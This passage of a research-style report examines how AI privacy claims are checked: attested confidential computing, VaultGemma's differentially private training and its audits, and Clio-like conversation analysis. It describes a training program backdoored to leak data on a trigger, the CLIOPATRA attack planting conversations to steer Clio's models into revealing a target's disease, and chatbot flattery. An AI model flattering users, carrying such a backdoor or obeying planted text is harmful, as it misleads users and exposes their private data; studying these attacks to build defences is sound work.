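Compression is a bigger problem for the audit. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could test the compressed model, offer users the uncompressed one, and treat the score as an approximation. But the uncompressed model scored 7.5 points higher on general knowledge and produced slightly more toxic replies. A regulator who needs an exact score should insist on testing the version that users get.

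Newer hardware makes this much easier. Schnabl and colleagues expected protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to about fivefold. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that protecting a GPU now adds less than 7% to the work of running a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. The 2025 design could not protect several GPUs together, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes hardware that also encrypts the data passing between them.

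The closest successor so far is the 2026 test of Gemini with secret questions by Trask and colleagues. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* adapts the idea to AI systems that assess applications for public grants. It notes that Microsoft's Azure cloud already offers a service whose public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model gets before each request). The prompt belongs on that list because a provider could change the model's behaviour by changing the prompt, without changing the weights.

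### What an attestation leaves open

An attestation identifies software but doesn't show whether the software is any good. If a lender's model discriminated against women, its attestation would be as valid as that of a fair model. For PCC, someone still has to read the published software and judge whether it does what Apple promises. An attested benchmark score adds evidence about behaviour, but only on the questions in that benchmark, and it doesn't show who wrote them or whether they were suitable.

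Users must also trust the chip maker. Anyone who can sign false attestations can make any software look approved, and a chip designer could build in a way to copy data. In Schnabl and colleagues' test, Amazon both supplied the protection technology and ran the cloud service. The researchers suggest running the same audit on hardware from several companies, so that people can choose which result to believe. This makes the score harder to fake but increases the risk of exposing the model and the questions, because a flaw in any one of the systems could leak them.

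Physical access is another weakness. Researchers have recently published physical attacks on the AMD and Intel technologies that many of these services use. Trail of Bits says that AMD's technology is not designed to fully withstand advanced physical attacks, which leaves cloud operators to guard the machines. Meta acknowledges that such attacks could defeat the protection, but points to its encrypted memory, data centre security and the relay that makes individual users hard to target. After the Trail of Bits review, Meta also added controls on which processors its system trusts. Apple says it takes high-resolution images of the components in its own PCC servers before sealing them, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the servers arrive at the data centre. Apple also says it does not rely on the chip makers' protections alone on Google's servers.

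These measures make an attack by an outsider or a single employee much harder. They are weaker against the operator, which controls the building. In its own data centres, Apple is the operator, and it also designs the chips and writes the software.

### Misuse that nobody can see

AI companies often read or scan conversations to find people using their models for fraud, hacking or abuse. A service that keeps its promise that nobody can read requests has to give up much of this monitoring. This mattered less when Meta's system only summarised messages, but in May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which uses the same technology for open-ended conversations with its chatbot. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* reports that Meta's engineers and logging systems cannot access the contents. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the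 question of who can scrutinise an AI system when even its provider cannot see what users asked.

Automatic checks can still run inside the protected environment. A second AI model checks Meta's message summaries against the company's standards, and Google's system filters responses in a similar way. Such filters can block a harmful answer without showing it to anyone.

Misuse that becomes visible only over time is much harder to catch. Someone planning an attack could split the work into harmless-looking questions and ask them in separate sessions. A system that deletes each session and hides the user's identity cannot connect the questions. It also cannot easily ban a repeat offender, and investigators will find no record after a crime. Staff cannot review the filter's mistakes either, unless users report them.

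In Schnabl and colleagues' design, a user who gets a harmful answer can show it to a regulator as evidence, along with the signed statement that links the answer to the audited model. The provider could not then deny that its model produced the answer. This helps when the user is the victim, but someone misusing the model has no reason to report its answers.

The same lack of records makes fairness harder to check. LinkedIn could compare how its systems treated different groups because it had stored the results. A service that deletes everything would have to make these comparisons inside the protected environment and release only totals, perhaps with noise added. Software in that environment could also summarise conversations without showing them to staff, but it would have to keep some information after answering, which Apple promises not to do. Providers that make this promise have to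 do more of their testing before release, on questions that may differ from the ones people ask in private.

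## VaultGemma: testing a claim that training data stayed private

Apple can delete a request after its servers have answered it, but deleting training data protects privacy much less, because a language model may have memorised parts of the data and can repeat them to strangers. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained with differential privacy to prevent this. As with Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the claim being tested is about privacy itself.

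In its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), Google claims that ε is at most 2.0 and δ is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ (about one in nine billion) for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words). Delta (δ) is a small amount by which a result's probability may exceed the usual e^ε limit.

The guarantee covers all of the model's initial training, on a collection of 13 trillion tokens from web pages, code and scientific articles. Developers often use differential privacy only when they fine-tune a finished model on new data, which leaves the original training data unprotected. But if a hospital later fine-tunes VaultGemma on patient records without differential privacy, Google's guarantee does not cover those records.

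### The cost in performance

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of about the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2 from 2019. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of the tests.

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
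| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google reports scores for both VaultGemma and GPT-2 on six tests, and each model did better on three. Google describes VaultGemma's performance as similar to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2.

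*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports the percentage of each model's factual statements that were correct. On AI topics, the average was 43% for VaultGemma, 52% for Gemma 3 and 28% for GPT-2. On science topics, VaultGemma was no better than GPT-2, at about 39%.

### How private training works

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text. For each sequence, the training software calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change every parameter to predict that sequence better. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of sequences and uses the average to adjust the model. An unusual sequence can have a very large gradient, which makes the sequence easier for the model to memorise.

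The standard private method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), limits and hides each sequence's influence:

1. **Sample.** The software picks a random batch, in which every sequence has the same small chance of appearing.
2. **Clip.** It shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length. If the limit is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) is short enough to stay as it is.
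3. **Add noise.** It sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise is proportional to the clipping limit, so it can mask the most that one sequence could contribute.
4. **Update.** It divides by the batch size and adjusts the model.
5. **Account.** After repeating these steps many times, it adds up the privacy loss.

Google trained VaultGemma for 100,000 updates, with batches averaging about 518,000 sequences. The noise on each parameter had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping limit. Across a billion parameters, the noise was about 19,000 times as long as the longest gradient one sequence could contribute. The sum of the gradients from 518,000 sequences can be up to 27 times as long as the noise, but with 5,000 sequences it would be at most about a quarter as long. Private training therefore needs very large batches, and Google used 2,048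 of its AI chips for this small model.

The privacy accounting includes the effect of random sampling, which makes the total privacy loss far smaller than if every update had used every sequence. Thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so each had roughly a 1 in 24,500 chance of joining any given batch. Each sequence took part in about four of the 100,000 updates, and someone studying the finished model does not know which four.

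### What ε = 2 means for a membership test

For membership inference on fine-tuned language models, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, score each text like this:

score = ln Pr(text | model after training) − ln Pr(text | model before training)

Training on a text makes a model assign it a higher probability. The test subtracts the text's earlier probability because a commonplace sentence is probable under almost any model. If the resulting score exceeds some threshold, the test labels the text as part of the training data.

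Differential privacy limits every such test, including those that nobody has invented yet. Applying the definition to the result "member" gives

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false alarm rate + δ

At ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. Ignoring δ, a test that wrongly flags 1% of the texts outside the training data can therefore detect at most about 7.4% of those inside it.

The typical risk is probably much lower, because ε has to cover even results that almost never occur. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give a formula that limits average accuracy instead. For T updates, a sampling probability of q and a noise level of σ, the privacy loss on a different scale is

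ρ = T × ln(1 + q² × (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

Suppose someone guesses whether a sequence was in the training data, starting from even odds. When ρ is small, they can be right at most about ½ + ¼√ρ of the time. If Google used all 13 trillion tokens, VaultGemma's published settings give a ρ of about 0.002, which limits accuracy to about 51%. An ε of 2 alone would allow accuracy of up to 88%.

### When one person's data fill several sequences

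These limits protect individual sequences, not people. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It also gave some sources more weight, so a single document could appear up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit.

If a person's details appear in k sequences, the combined guarantee weakens to kε. With two sequences, the combined ε is 4, and a test with a 1% false-alarm rate could detect up to 55% of such people. With three, the limit is nearly 100%, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. Seven copies of a sequence have a combined ε of 14. The real risk may be far below these limits, but Google has not published a figure for whole documents or for people.

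Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that appeared in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that appeared in many. A phone number on a single page is therefore well protected, while one that data brokers have copied onto hundreds of pages may not be.

Repetition also helps attackers in practice. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the language model OLMo 2, found that most long documents were hard to identify individually as training data after the model had seen them once, but repeated exposure could make them substantially easier to detect. It also found that a few dozen documents were enough to show that a whole collection had been in the training data, provided the comparison texts came from the same kind of source.

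Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user would be better where the data clearly belong to particular users. A company training on customers' emails could do this by limiting each customer's total contribution. Web text rarely shows whose data it contains, so Google's choice to protect sequences instead is understandable. But Google DeepMind says on its *VaultGemma* product page that the model "helps ensure privacy compliance". Privacy law protects people, so a buyer can't rely on a guarantee that covers only sequences.

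### Testing with inserted records

Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes a software library that anyone can inspect. Google used parts of this library to train VaultGemma and released the model's weights. Neither the library nor the weights show that Google ran the software with the stated settings.

In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out that noise makes a model worse, so a company might cheat by reducing it, skipping the clipping or protecting only some updates. Mistakes can also weaken the protection. Ge and colleagues cite a finding that Apple had left it switched off in one part of its differential privacy system.

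Google tested its own model for memorisation by giving VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million samples of training text and checking whether it continued with the next 50. It found no exact or near matches, whereas every Gemma model it had trained without differential privacy produced some. This is good evidence against verbatim copying, but a membership test can succeed even when a model never repeats the text.

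A more demanding audit uses inserted test records, also called canaries. The auditor adds some to the training data, leaves similar ones out, and runs a membership test on both sets. Rearranging the earlier limit, and again ignoring δ, gives

ε ≥ ln(detection rate ÷ false alarm rate)

Suppose the test detects 30% of the inserted records and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Then ε is at least ln 30, or about 3.4, which would refute a claim that ε is at most 2.

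The auditor must also allow for chance. If those rates came from 1,000 independent trials with a record and 1,000 without, ε would be at least about 2.7 with 95% confidence, and the claim would still fail. With 100 of each, the lower limit would fall to about 1.4, which is consistent with the claim.

The best canaries are unusual enough to leave a trace but similar enough to real data for the model to learn them. Mitchell and colleagues had a language model, set to make less predictable word choices, write canaries and inserted them into a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. Because these canaries contain nobody's private data, an auditor can safely insert each one several times. Repeated canaries would be a useful test for VaultGemma, whose guarantee is weakest for repeated text. Google's technical report does not mention any audit with canaries.

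### Auditing in a single training run

Until recently, a careful audit meant training a model hundreds of times, with and without a particular record. Some auditors saved time by testing many canaries in one run, but nobody had proved that they could treat the results as independent. Steinke and colleagues supplied a proof for the following method:

1. The auditor tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it.
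2. The developer trains the model once.
3. The auditor scores every canary, guesses that those with the highest scores were in and those with the lowest were out, and skips the doubtful ones.
4. The auditor counts the correct guesses.

If the training satisfies ε-differential privacy, the number of correct guesses should be no higher than if each had an independent chance of

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

This is the probability of keeping a true answer in LinkedIn's randomised response, but with two possible answers instead of six. At ε = 2, it is 88%, so 95 correct guesses out of 100 would happen less than 2% of the time and would be strong evidence against the claim.

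Steinke and colleagues tried this on a model that classifies small photographs, which they had trained with a proven ε of 4. The audit showed that ε was at least 1.8.

Later methods get closer to the true value. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared their method with the original and with one that Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri published in 2025. Earlier methods turn each canary's score into a yes-or-no guess, which discards information. Agrawal and colleagues keep the scores, which follow a bell curve, and measure how far the curve for inserted canaries has shifted from the curve for canaries that were left out. They also planted three errors in training runs with a claimed ε of 8.

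| Training run | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many updates, with no extra noise | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Examples sampled twice as often as the accounting assumed | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

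An audit catches an error when its figure exceeds 8. The 2026 method caught all three, the 2025 method two, and the original none.

However, the 2026 method requires the auditor to see the noisy gradients at every update. According to *UniAud* (2025), single-run audits are much weaker when the auditor sees only the finished model. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) raised the lower limits considerably by using better canaries, but the improvement was less consistent for claims of ε = 1 and sometimes for ε = 2, VaultGemma's claimed level.

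It is also too late to insert canaries into VaultGemma's training data. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using identifiers that were already in the data instead. But the auditor has to know which identifiers the developer trained on, and Google has not released VaultGemma's training text.

### Why passing an audit proves little

An audit can refute a privacy claim but cannot prove one, because a better test might detect more leakage. The original single-run method gave a figure of 5.5 for a model whose true ε was 22, so an auditor relying on it would have accepted a false claim that ε was 8.

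A developer can also improve an audit result without improving the proven guarantee. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter that removes unusual examples during training. The proven ε stayed the same, but the figure from a wide range of audits fell to about zero. Either the filtered training is more private than anyone has proved, or the audits miss something, and Modi and colleagues do not claim to know which. The filter could also remove examples from small minorities, though the paper reports that this effect was mild when the groups were large enough.

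A dishonest developer could go further and hide a trigger in the training program. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes such a program, which normally produces an ordinary private model but outputs the training data when the trigger is present. An auditor who examines only the released models and never sets off the trigger would find nothing wrong, even though the program provides no differential privacy.

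### Proving that the training followed the rules

Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a company carried out private training correctly. The auditor doesn't have to search for leaks or see the data, and the process works like this:

1. The company and the auditor agree on the settings, such as the clipping limit, the noise and the number of updates.
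2. The company commits to its training data.
3. The two sides create a random starting number together by coin tossing, the technique AudiFair uses to generate test data.
4. The company trains the model, using this number to generate all the randomness. It proves that it sampled, clipped, added noise and updated the model as agreed.
5. The auditor checks the proof and calculates ε from the settings.

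The third step stops the company from trying many sets of noise and keeping the one that harms the model least. Unlike in the simple version of coin tossing, the company never opens its commitment, because an auditor who knew the noise could subtract it and learn about the training data.

The proof takes a long time. In one test, Shamsabadi and colleagues took about 100 hours to certify an image classifier with 91% accuracy at ε = 0.55. A version with 80% accuracy took four hours. Both were simple logistic regression models that used image features extracted by a larger network. That network had already been trained on public images, and the proof did not cover that training.

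This method is far too slow for VaultGemma, whose training required about 52 billion gradients for individual sequences. Shamsabadi and colleagues needed about three seconds to prove one gradient for a model with 8,192 input features. At that speed, proving 52 billion would take about 5,000 years on the same equipment, and each of VaultGemma's gradients involves vastly more calculation.

Newer systems improve parts of the process. *VeriDP* proves each update separately, so an auditor does not have to wait for one certificate at the end. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* describes proofs that take less work to check than the training itself, but they cover only a class of simpler models that excludes neural networks. Ge and colleagues say that zero-knowledge proofs can still multiply the work by more than 1,000, even for a model with 10 million parameters.

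Ge and colleagues propose using trusted hardware instead. A protected processor generates the noise and updates the model, while ordinary graphics chips calculate the gradients. The processor repeats a random sample of those calculations to catch cheating. With this setup, private training of language models took 4.4–14.9% longer. The random checks could miss a company that cheats only rarely. In the attacks the researchers tried, tampering with fewer than 50 updates brought little benefit, but they do not claim to have tested every possible attack. The auditor also has to trust the chip maker, as Apple's users do.

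### What neither method covers

As with the fairness certificates, a valid proof guarantees only the exact statement proved. Confidential-DPproof shows that the company trained on the sealed data as agreed, but not what the company did to the data beforehand. A company could copy one person's details into many records before sealing the data. Each record would get the certified protection, but the person would get much weaker protection. An audit with canaries would not reveal this either, unless the auditor inserted repeated canaries to imitate the copying.

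The proof also does not cover the mathematics that turns the settings into ε. In the tested version of Confidential-DPproof, the company shuffles the data and divides it into batches, but the usual calculation assumes that each example has an independent chance of joining each batch. Shamsabadi and colleagues say that correcting this would add very little overhead.

A company may use some data outside the private training. Google built VaultGemma's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, without differential privacy, so the guarantee does not cover the text used to build it. An audit or a proof also cannot show that a company had the right to collect its training data, or that it deleted the original files when it said it would.

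## Clio: studying chatbot conversations without reading them

People tell chatbots private things about their health, debts and marriages, and providers keep many of these conversations. Studying them helps providers check claims about how a chatbot behaves in real use. In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a system in which AI models read the conversations and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them.

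### What benchmarks cannot show

Suppose a provider claims that its chatbot rarely agrees with users who are wrong. In benchmark tests, it gives in on 1% of short factual questions and 20% of long arguments about relationships. The overall rate would be 2.9% if a tenth of real conversations were of the second kind, and 10.5% if half were. The right figure depends on what people actually ask, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

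Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) add in *Clio* that pre-release tests cover only the problems their writers thought of. Some misuse also can't be detected from a single conversation. One request for search keywords is harmless, but thousands of similar requests from automated accounts may come from a spam operation.

### Project Lily

The obvious way to find out what happens in chatbot conversations is to have people read them. In September 2026, 404 Media's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, including whole conversations, and rate the chatbot's replies. Leaked documents showed that the contractors were training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as a person. This work was meant to improve the model, but having people read conversations to test a claim about it would expose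 users in the same way.

The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information before they see the prompts. Some prompts still contained sensitive personal information, and OpenAI acknowledged that such details can get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that reviewers can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows past uses and where the person may live. OpenAI's page about the filter warns that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context.

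404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before the story appeared, but afterward pointed to a help page. Constantin notes that the EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not a later recipient could identify them. Anthropic also has people review chats from users who have switched on a setting that allows it, and says it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats.

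### How Clio works

Clio processes a sample of conversations in six steps:

1. **Extract.** A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details.
2. **Group.** Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers.
3. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
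4. **Describe.** A second model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. **Check.** Another model looks for private information in the descriptions, and Clio removes any group that fails.
6. **Arrange.** Clio sorts the groups into broader categories that analysts can browse.

For example, one user in a public dataset asked for a social media caption about video marketing for small businesses. Clio put the request in a group about writing captions, within a broader category about digital marketing. An analyst would see those two labels and the number of conversations under each, but not the request.

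Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. In a sample of one million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at just over 10%.

### How accurate the groups are

Clio's results are hard to check without reading the conversations, so Tamkin and colleagues relied largely on invented ones. They had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it got 84% right. Conversations that a model writes to fit a topic are probably tidier than real ones, so staff also read 200 real conversations, half of which Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. They judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations about several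 topics.

These figures show that Clio can identify what a conversation is about. Testing a claim about flattery requires judging how the chatbot behaved, which is harder. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the original paper did not validate such judgements, so nobody should cite its accuracy figures in support of them.

The appendix also describes how the results can mislead. If a question asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, the model will find a fault in every one unless it has the option of answering "nothing". The descriptions also tend to be exaggerated. For instance, Clio may label a correct answer given without hedging as "overconfidence". Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and Clio's groups to understand what those categories contain.

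### How much private information gets through

Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* tells users that, when the company uses Clio to study broad patterns, tests have confirmed its outputs contain no identifiable private information. The main published test covered 5,000 conversations. A model rated the text at each stage from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). A score of 3, which might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, counted as acceptable. About 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions scored below 3.

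The model that gave these ratings was wrong on about 2% of 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained invented private details. The ratings also covered few groups, about 50 if each group held 100 conversations, the size that Tamkin and colleagues assume in their cost estimate. Even if none of 50 groups showed a problem, private details could still appear in up to about 6% of groups overall.

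### What Clio found about misuse

Clio helped Anthropic find several kinds of coordinated abuse:

- Many accounts were asking for search keywords on the same topic, to produce spam. No single conversation broke the rules.
- Many accounts were using an identical, complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play.
- Several accounts were reselling access to Claude without permission.

In each case, authorised staff investigated further before Anthropic removed the accounts.

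Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to test Anthropic's own safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers looked for groups where its ratings differed from the classifiers' results. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, the second of which a benchmark writer probably would not have thought to test. The classifiers had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

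However, Anthropic switches off some of Clio's privacy protections for safety work. These runs have no minimum group size and no final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts, which Anthropic needs in order to ban anyone. The privacy test is therefore weak evidence of how well this use of Clio protects users. Even in these runs, Clio is poorly suited to finding a single dangerous conversation, because it looks for patterns across many. It also cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent.

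### An attack on Clio's protections

Clio's privacy depends on minimum group sizes and on models following instructions. Tamkin and colleagues say formal guarantees such as differential privacy are hard to apply to a system that produces rich descriptions. They argue that several imperfect layers of protection together make leaks very unlikely, but nobody can calculate the probability of a leak.

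In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio running on their own computers. They mixed invented medical conversations with about 1,000 public ones and played an attacker who knew a target's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker planted conversations meant to manipulate Clio's models, then tried to learn the target's disease from the group descriptions.

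When Claude models ran the system, an attacker who guessed only when confident named the disease of 17% of the targets and was right every time. When Qwen models ran it, the attacker named the disease of 65%, with almost no mistakes. Qwen is a family of open models, and Anthropic had not designed Clio's instructions for them. The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew. Against Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded with 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations but only 2% among 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues also found that a model checking the descriptions for private information missed major leaks.

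Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. It argues that an outsider would not know a study's questions or dates in advance, and that the planted conversations would have to be selected at random from a huge volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers who work with Anthropic, or people they know, could learn a study's design beforehand.

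In 2026 Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify people from group descriptions it was about to publish. The team identified nobody, though it linked one group to a popular open-source tool. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. The audit covered only attacks that use published material, so it did not test planted conversations. The risk to a typical user in a large study appears small, but neither the attack nor the audit establishes an upper limit.

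### Urania: adding a mathematical guarantee

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, present a Google system that adds differential privacy to a process like Clio's. One of its designers, Peter Kairouz, also worked on the attack against Clio. Urania adds random noise at three points:

1. It calculates the centre of each group with noise, so that no single conversation can move a centre much.
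2. It adds noise to the number of conversations in each group and skips groups that fall below a minimum.
3. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts.

Another model then writes each description from the group's most common keywords. In Clio, the model that writes the descriptions receives summaries of real conversations and has to leave out anything private. Urania's model receives only keywords that are already protected, so it has no private information to reveal even if an attacker manipulates it. Calculations on a differentially private result cannot weaken the privacy guarantee unless they use the original data again.

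The noise reduces the quality of the results. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of conversations and measured the share of topics from a simplified version of Clio that Urania also found. Each ε below is the total across all steps, including 1 for building the keyword list.

| Total ε | Share of topics found |
|---|---|
| No limit (no noise) | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
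| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

Even the strictest setting has an ε far above 1, the level experts generally consider strong, and it loses most of the topics, producing 300 groups compared with about 3,700 at the weakest noisy setting. The descriptions also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the version without noise filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A model used as a judge rated Urania's descriptions better in 62–70% of comparisons, but its average scores for both versions were below 1.4 out of 5.

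The paper's test for leaks is weak evidence in Urania's favour. Liu and colleagues tried to detect whether a set of 100 conversations included a particular sensitive one. They scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only 200 runs, chance typically moves each score by about 0.04, so the difference could easily be luck. The test also used an ε of 21, which allows a result to be more than a billion times as likely when a given conversation is included as when it is left out.

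### Urania at Google

In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (November 2026), Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues reported using Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people asked Google's Gemini to create or edit images. They sorted the conversations into about 800 groups, such as viral trends and product pictures, and compared the groups on 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user asked to remove someone from a photo. They did this without looking at any image or individual prompt. The total ε was at most 0.04, so including any one conversation could make a given result at most about 4% more likely.

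This is a far stronger guarantee than in the original tests, probably in large part because the conversations were a random sample. If each conversation has a probability q of being in the sample, and nobody outside knows which ones are, the combined guarantee is

ε(overall) = ln(1 + q × (e^ε − 1))

A system with an ε of 3 that samples one conversation in 1,000 therefore has an overall ε of about 0.02. VaultGemma's training benefits from random sampling in a similar way. Sampling at this rate leaves a company with billions of conversations enough to study, but would leave a small company too few.

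Urania's guarantee covers each conversation rather than each person, just as VaultGemma's covers each sequence. For someone with 25 conversations, an ε of 0.04 per conversation gives a combined ε of at most 1, but the original paper's strictest setting, an ε of 5, gives a bound of 125, which is too high to offer meaningful protection. Liu and colleagues describe protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem.

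### Fixed categories: OpenAI's study and SHIP

It is hard to use groups of similar conversations to answer questions that connect two facts, such as which medical tests doctors suggest for which symptoms. An alternative is to have a model fill in a table with a row for each conversation and a column for each attribute. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT as an example of this approach. The study sorted conversations into categories chosen in advance and did not use differential privacy. Fixed categories such as "health" or "coding" reveal much less about a person than free text does, and make results easy to compare over time. But they can miss uses that nobody expected, which Clio was designed to find.

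SHIP, which comes mainly from Google Research, tries to combine the advantages of both approaches. An analyst first lists the questions to answer, and a model identifies the attributes needed to answer them. Another model suggests categories from the conversations. SHIP keeps a category only if its noisy count is high enough, then has a model propose likely categories that the noise may have hidden. Finally, it releases a table of artificial records that preserves the important connections between attributes. Analysts can query this table as often as they like without using more of the privacy budget.

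In tests on public conversations, SHIP answered factual questions correctly an average of 12.7 percentage points more often than the best earlier private method. It still had trouble with questions about long conversations that keep changing topic.

| | How it sorts conversations | What limits leaks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | Finds groups in the data | Instructions to models, minimum group sizes and a model's check | Nobody can calculate the risk of a leak |
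| OpenAI's study | Uses categories chosen in advance | Categories that contain little detail | Can miss unexpected uses |
| Urania | Finds groups in the data, with noise | Differential privacy for each conversation | Loses many topics and much detail |
| SHIP | Finds some categories and has a model propose others | Differential privacy for each conversation | Needs the analyst's questions in advance |

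The best privacy protection depends on the claim being checked. To publish how often people ask for medical advice, a provider needs only a few large categories, so it can add noise without losing much accuracy. A search for new kinds of abuse depends on rare details, which noise removes first, and someone has to be able to trace those details to an account. Strict access controls are a more realistic protection for that work than differential privacy.

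### What outsiders can check

In all these systems, only the provider has the conversations. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a partial remedy tested that year by Anthropic, which has renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights". Researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic ran the questions they wrote and gave them only totals and group descriptions. It could review their work for privacy, safety, confidential information and accuracy, but it could not block findings for being embarrassing.

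The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential work (work that affects others or is hard to undo) to Claude in over half of the conversations. The Oxford group found that users pushed back more when Claude refused or disagreed. Both findings depend on Claude's judgement of conversations that the researchers could not read.

This makes mistakes hard to notice. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check the answers against the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude conversations do, and some questions that worked on it gave misleading results on Claude data. Anthropic removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had distorted them.

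Anthropic also removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, mainly those describing how users got around its safeguards. It told the researchers why each time and published the data they received. Outsiders can check the published descriptions for private details and try the method on public conversations, but they cannot confirm that Anthropic drew a fair sample, ran the questions as agreed or shared every other group. Rerunning a study would not confirm this either, because two runs on the same data produce different groups.

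Planting test records, as auditors of private training do, would not work well here because a system that protects individual conversations is supposed to hide whether any particular one was included. An auditor would have to plant enough conversations to form a visible group, which is close to the attack that Anthropic wants to prevent.

Trusted hardware could provide some of the missing evidence. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier Google system in which a model summarises conversations inside a trusted execution environment and the system adds noise to the totals. With remote attestation, outsiders could verify which program had processed the conversations. The provider would still choose which conversations to load. Only someone with the original logs, such as an opponent who obtains them in a lawsuit, could check whether the provider had left any out.

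## The New York Times v. OpenAI: testing claims on 20 million chat logs

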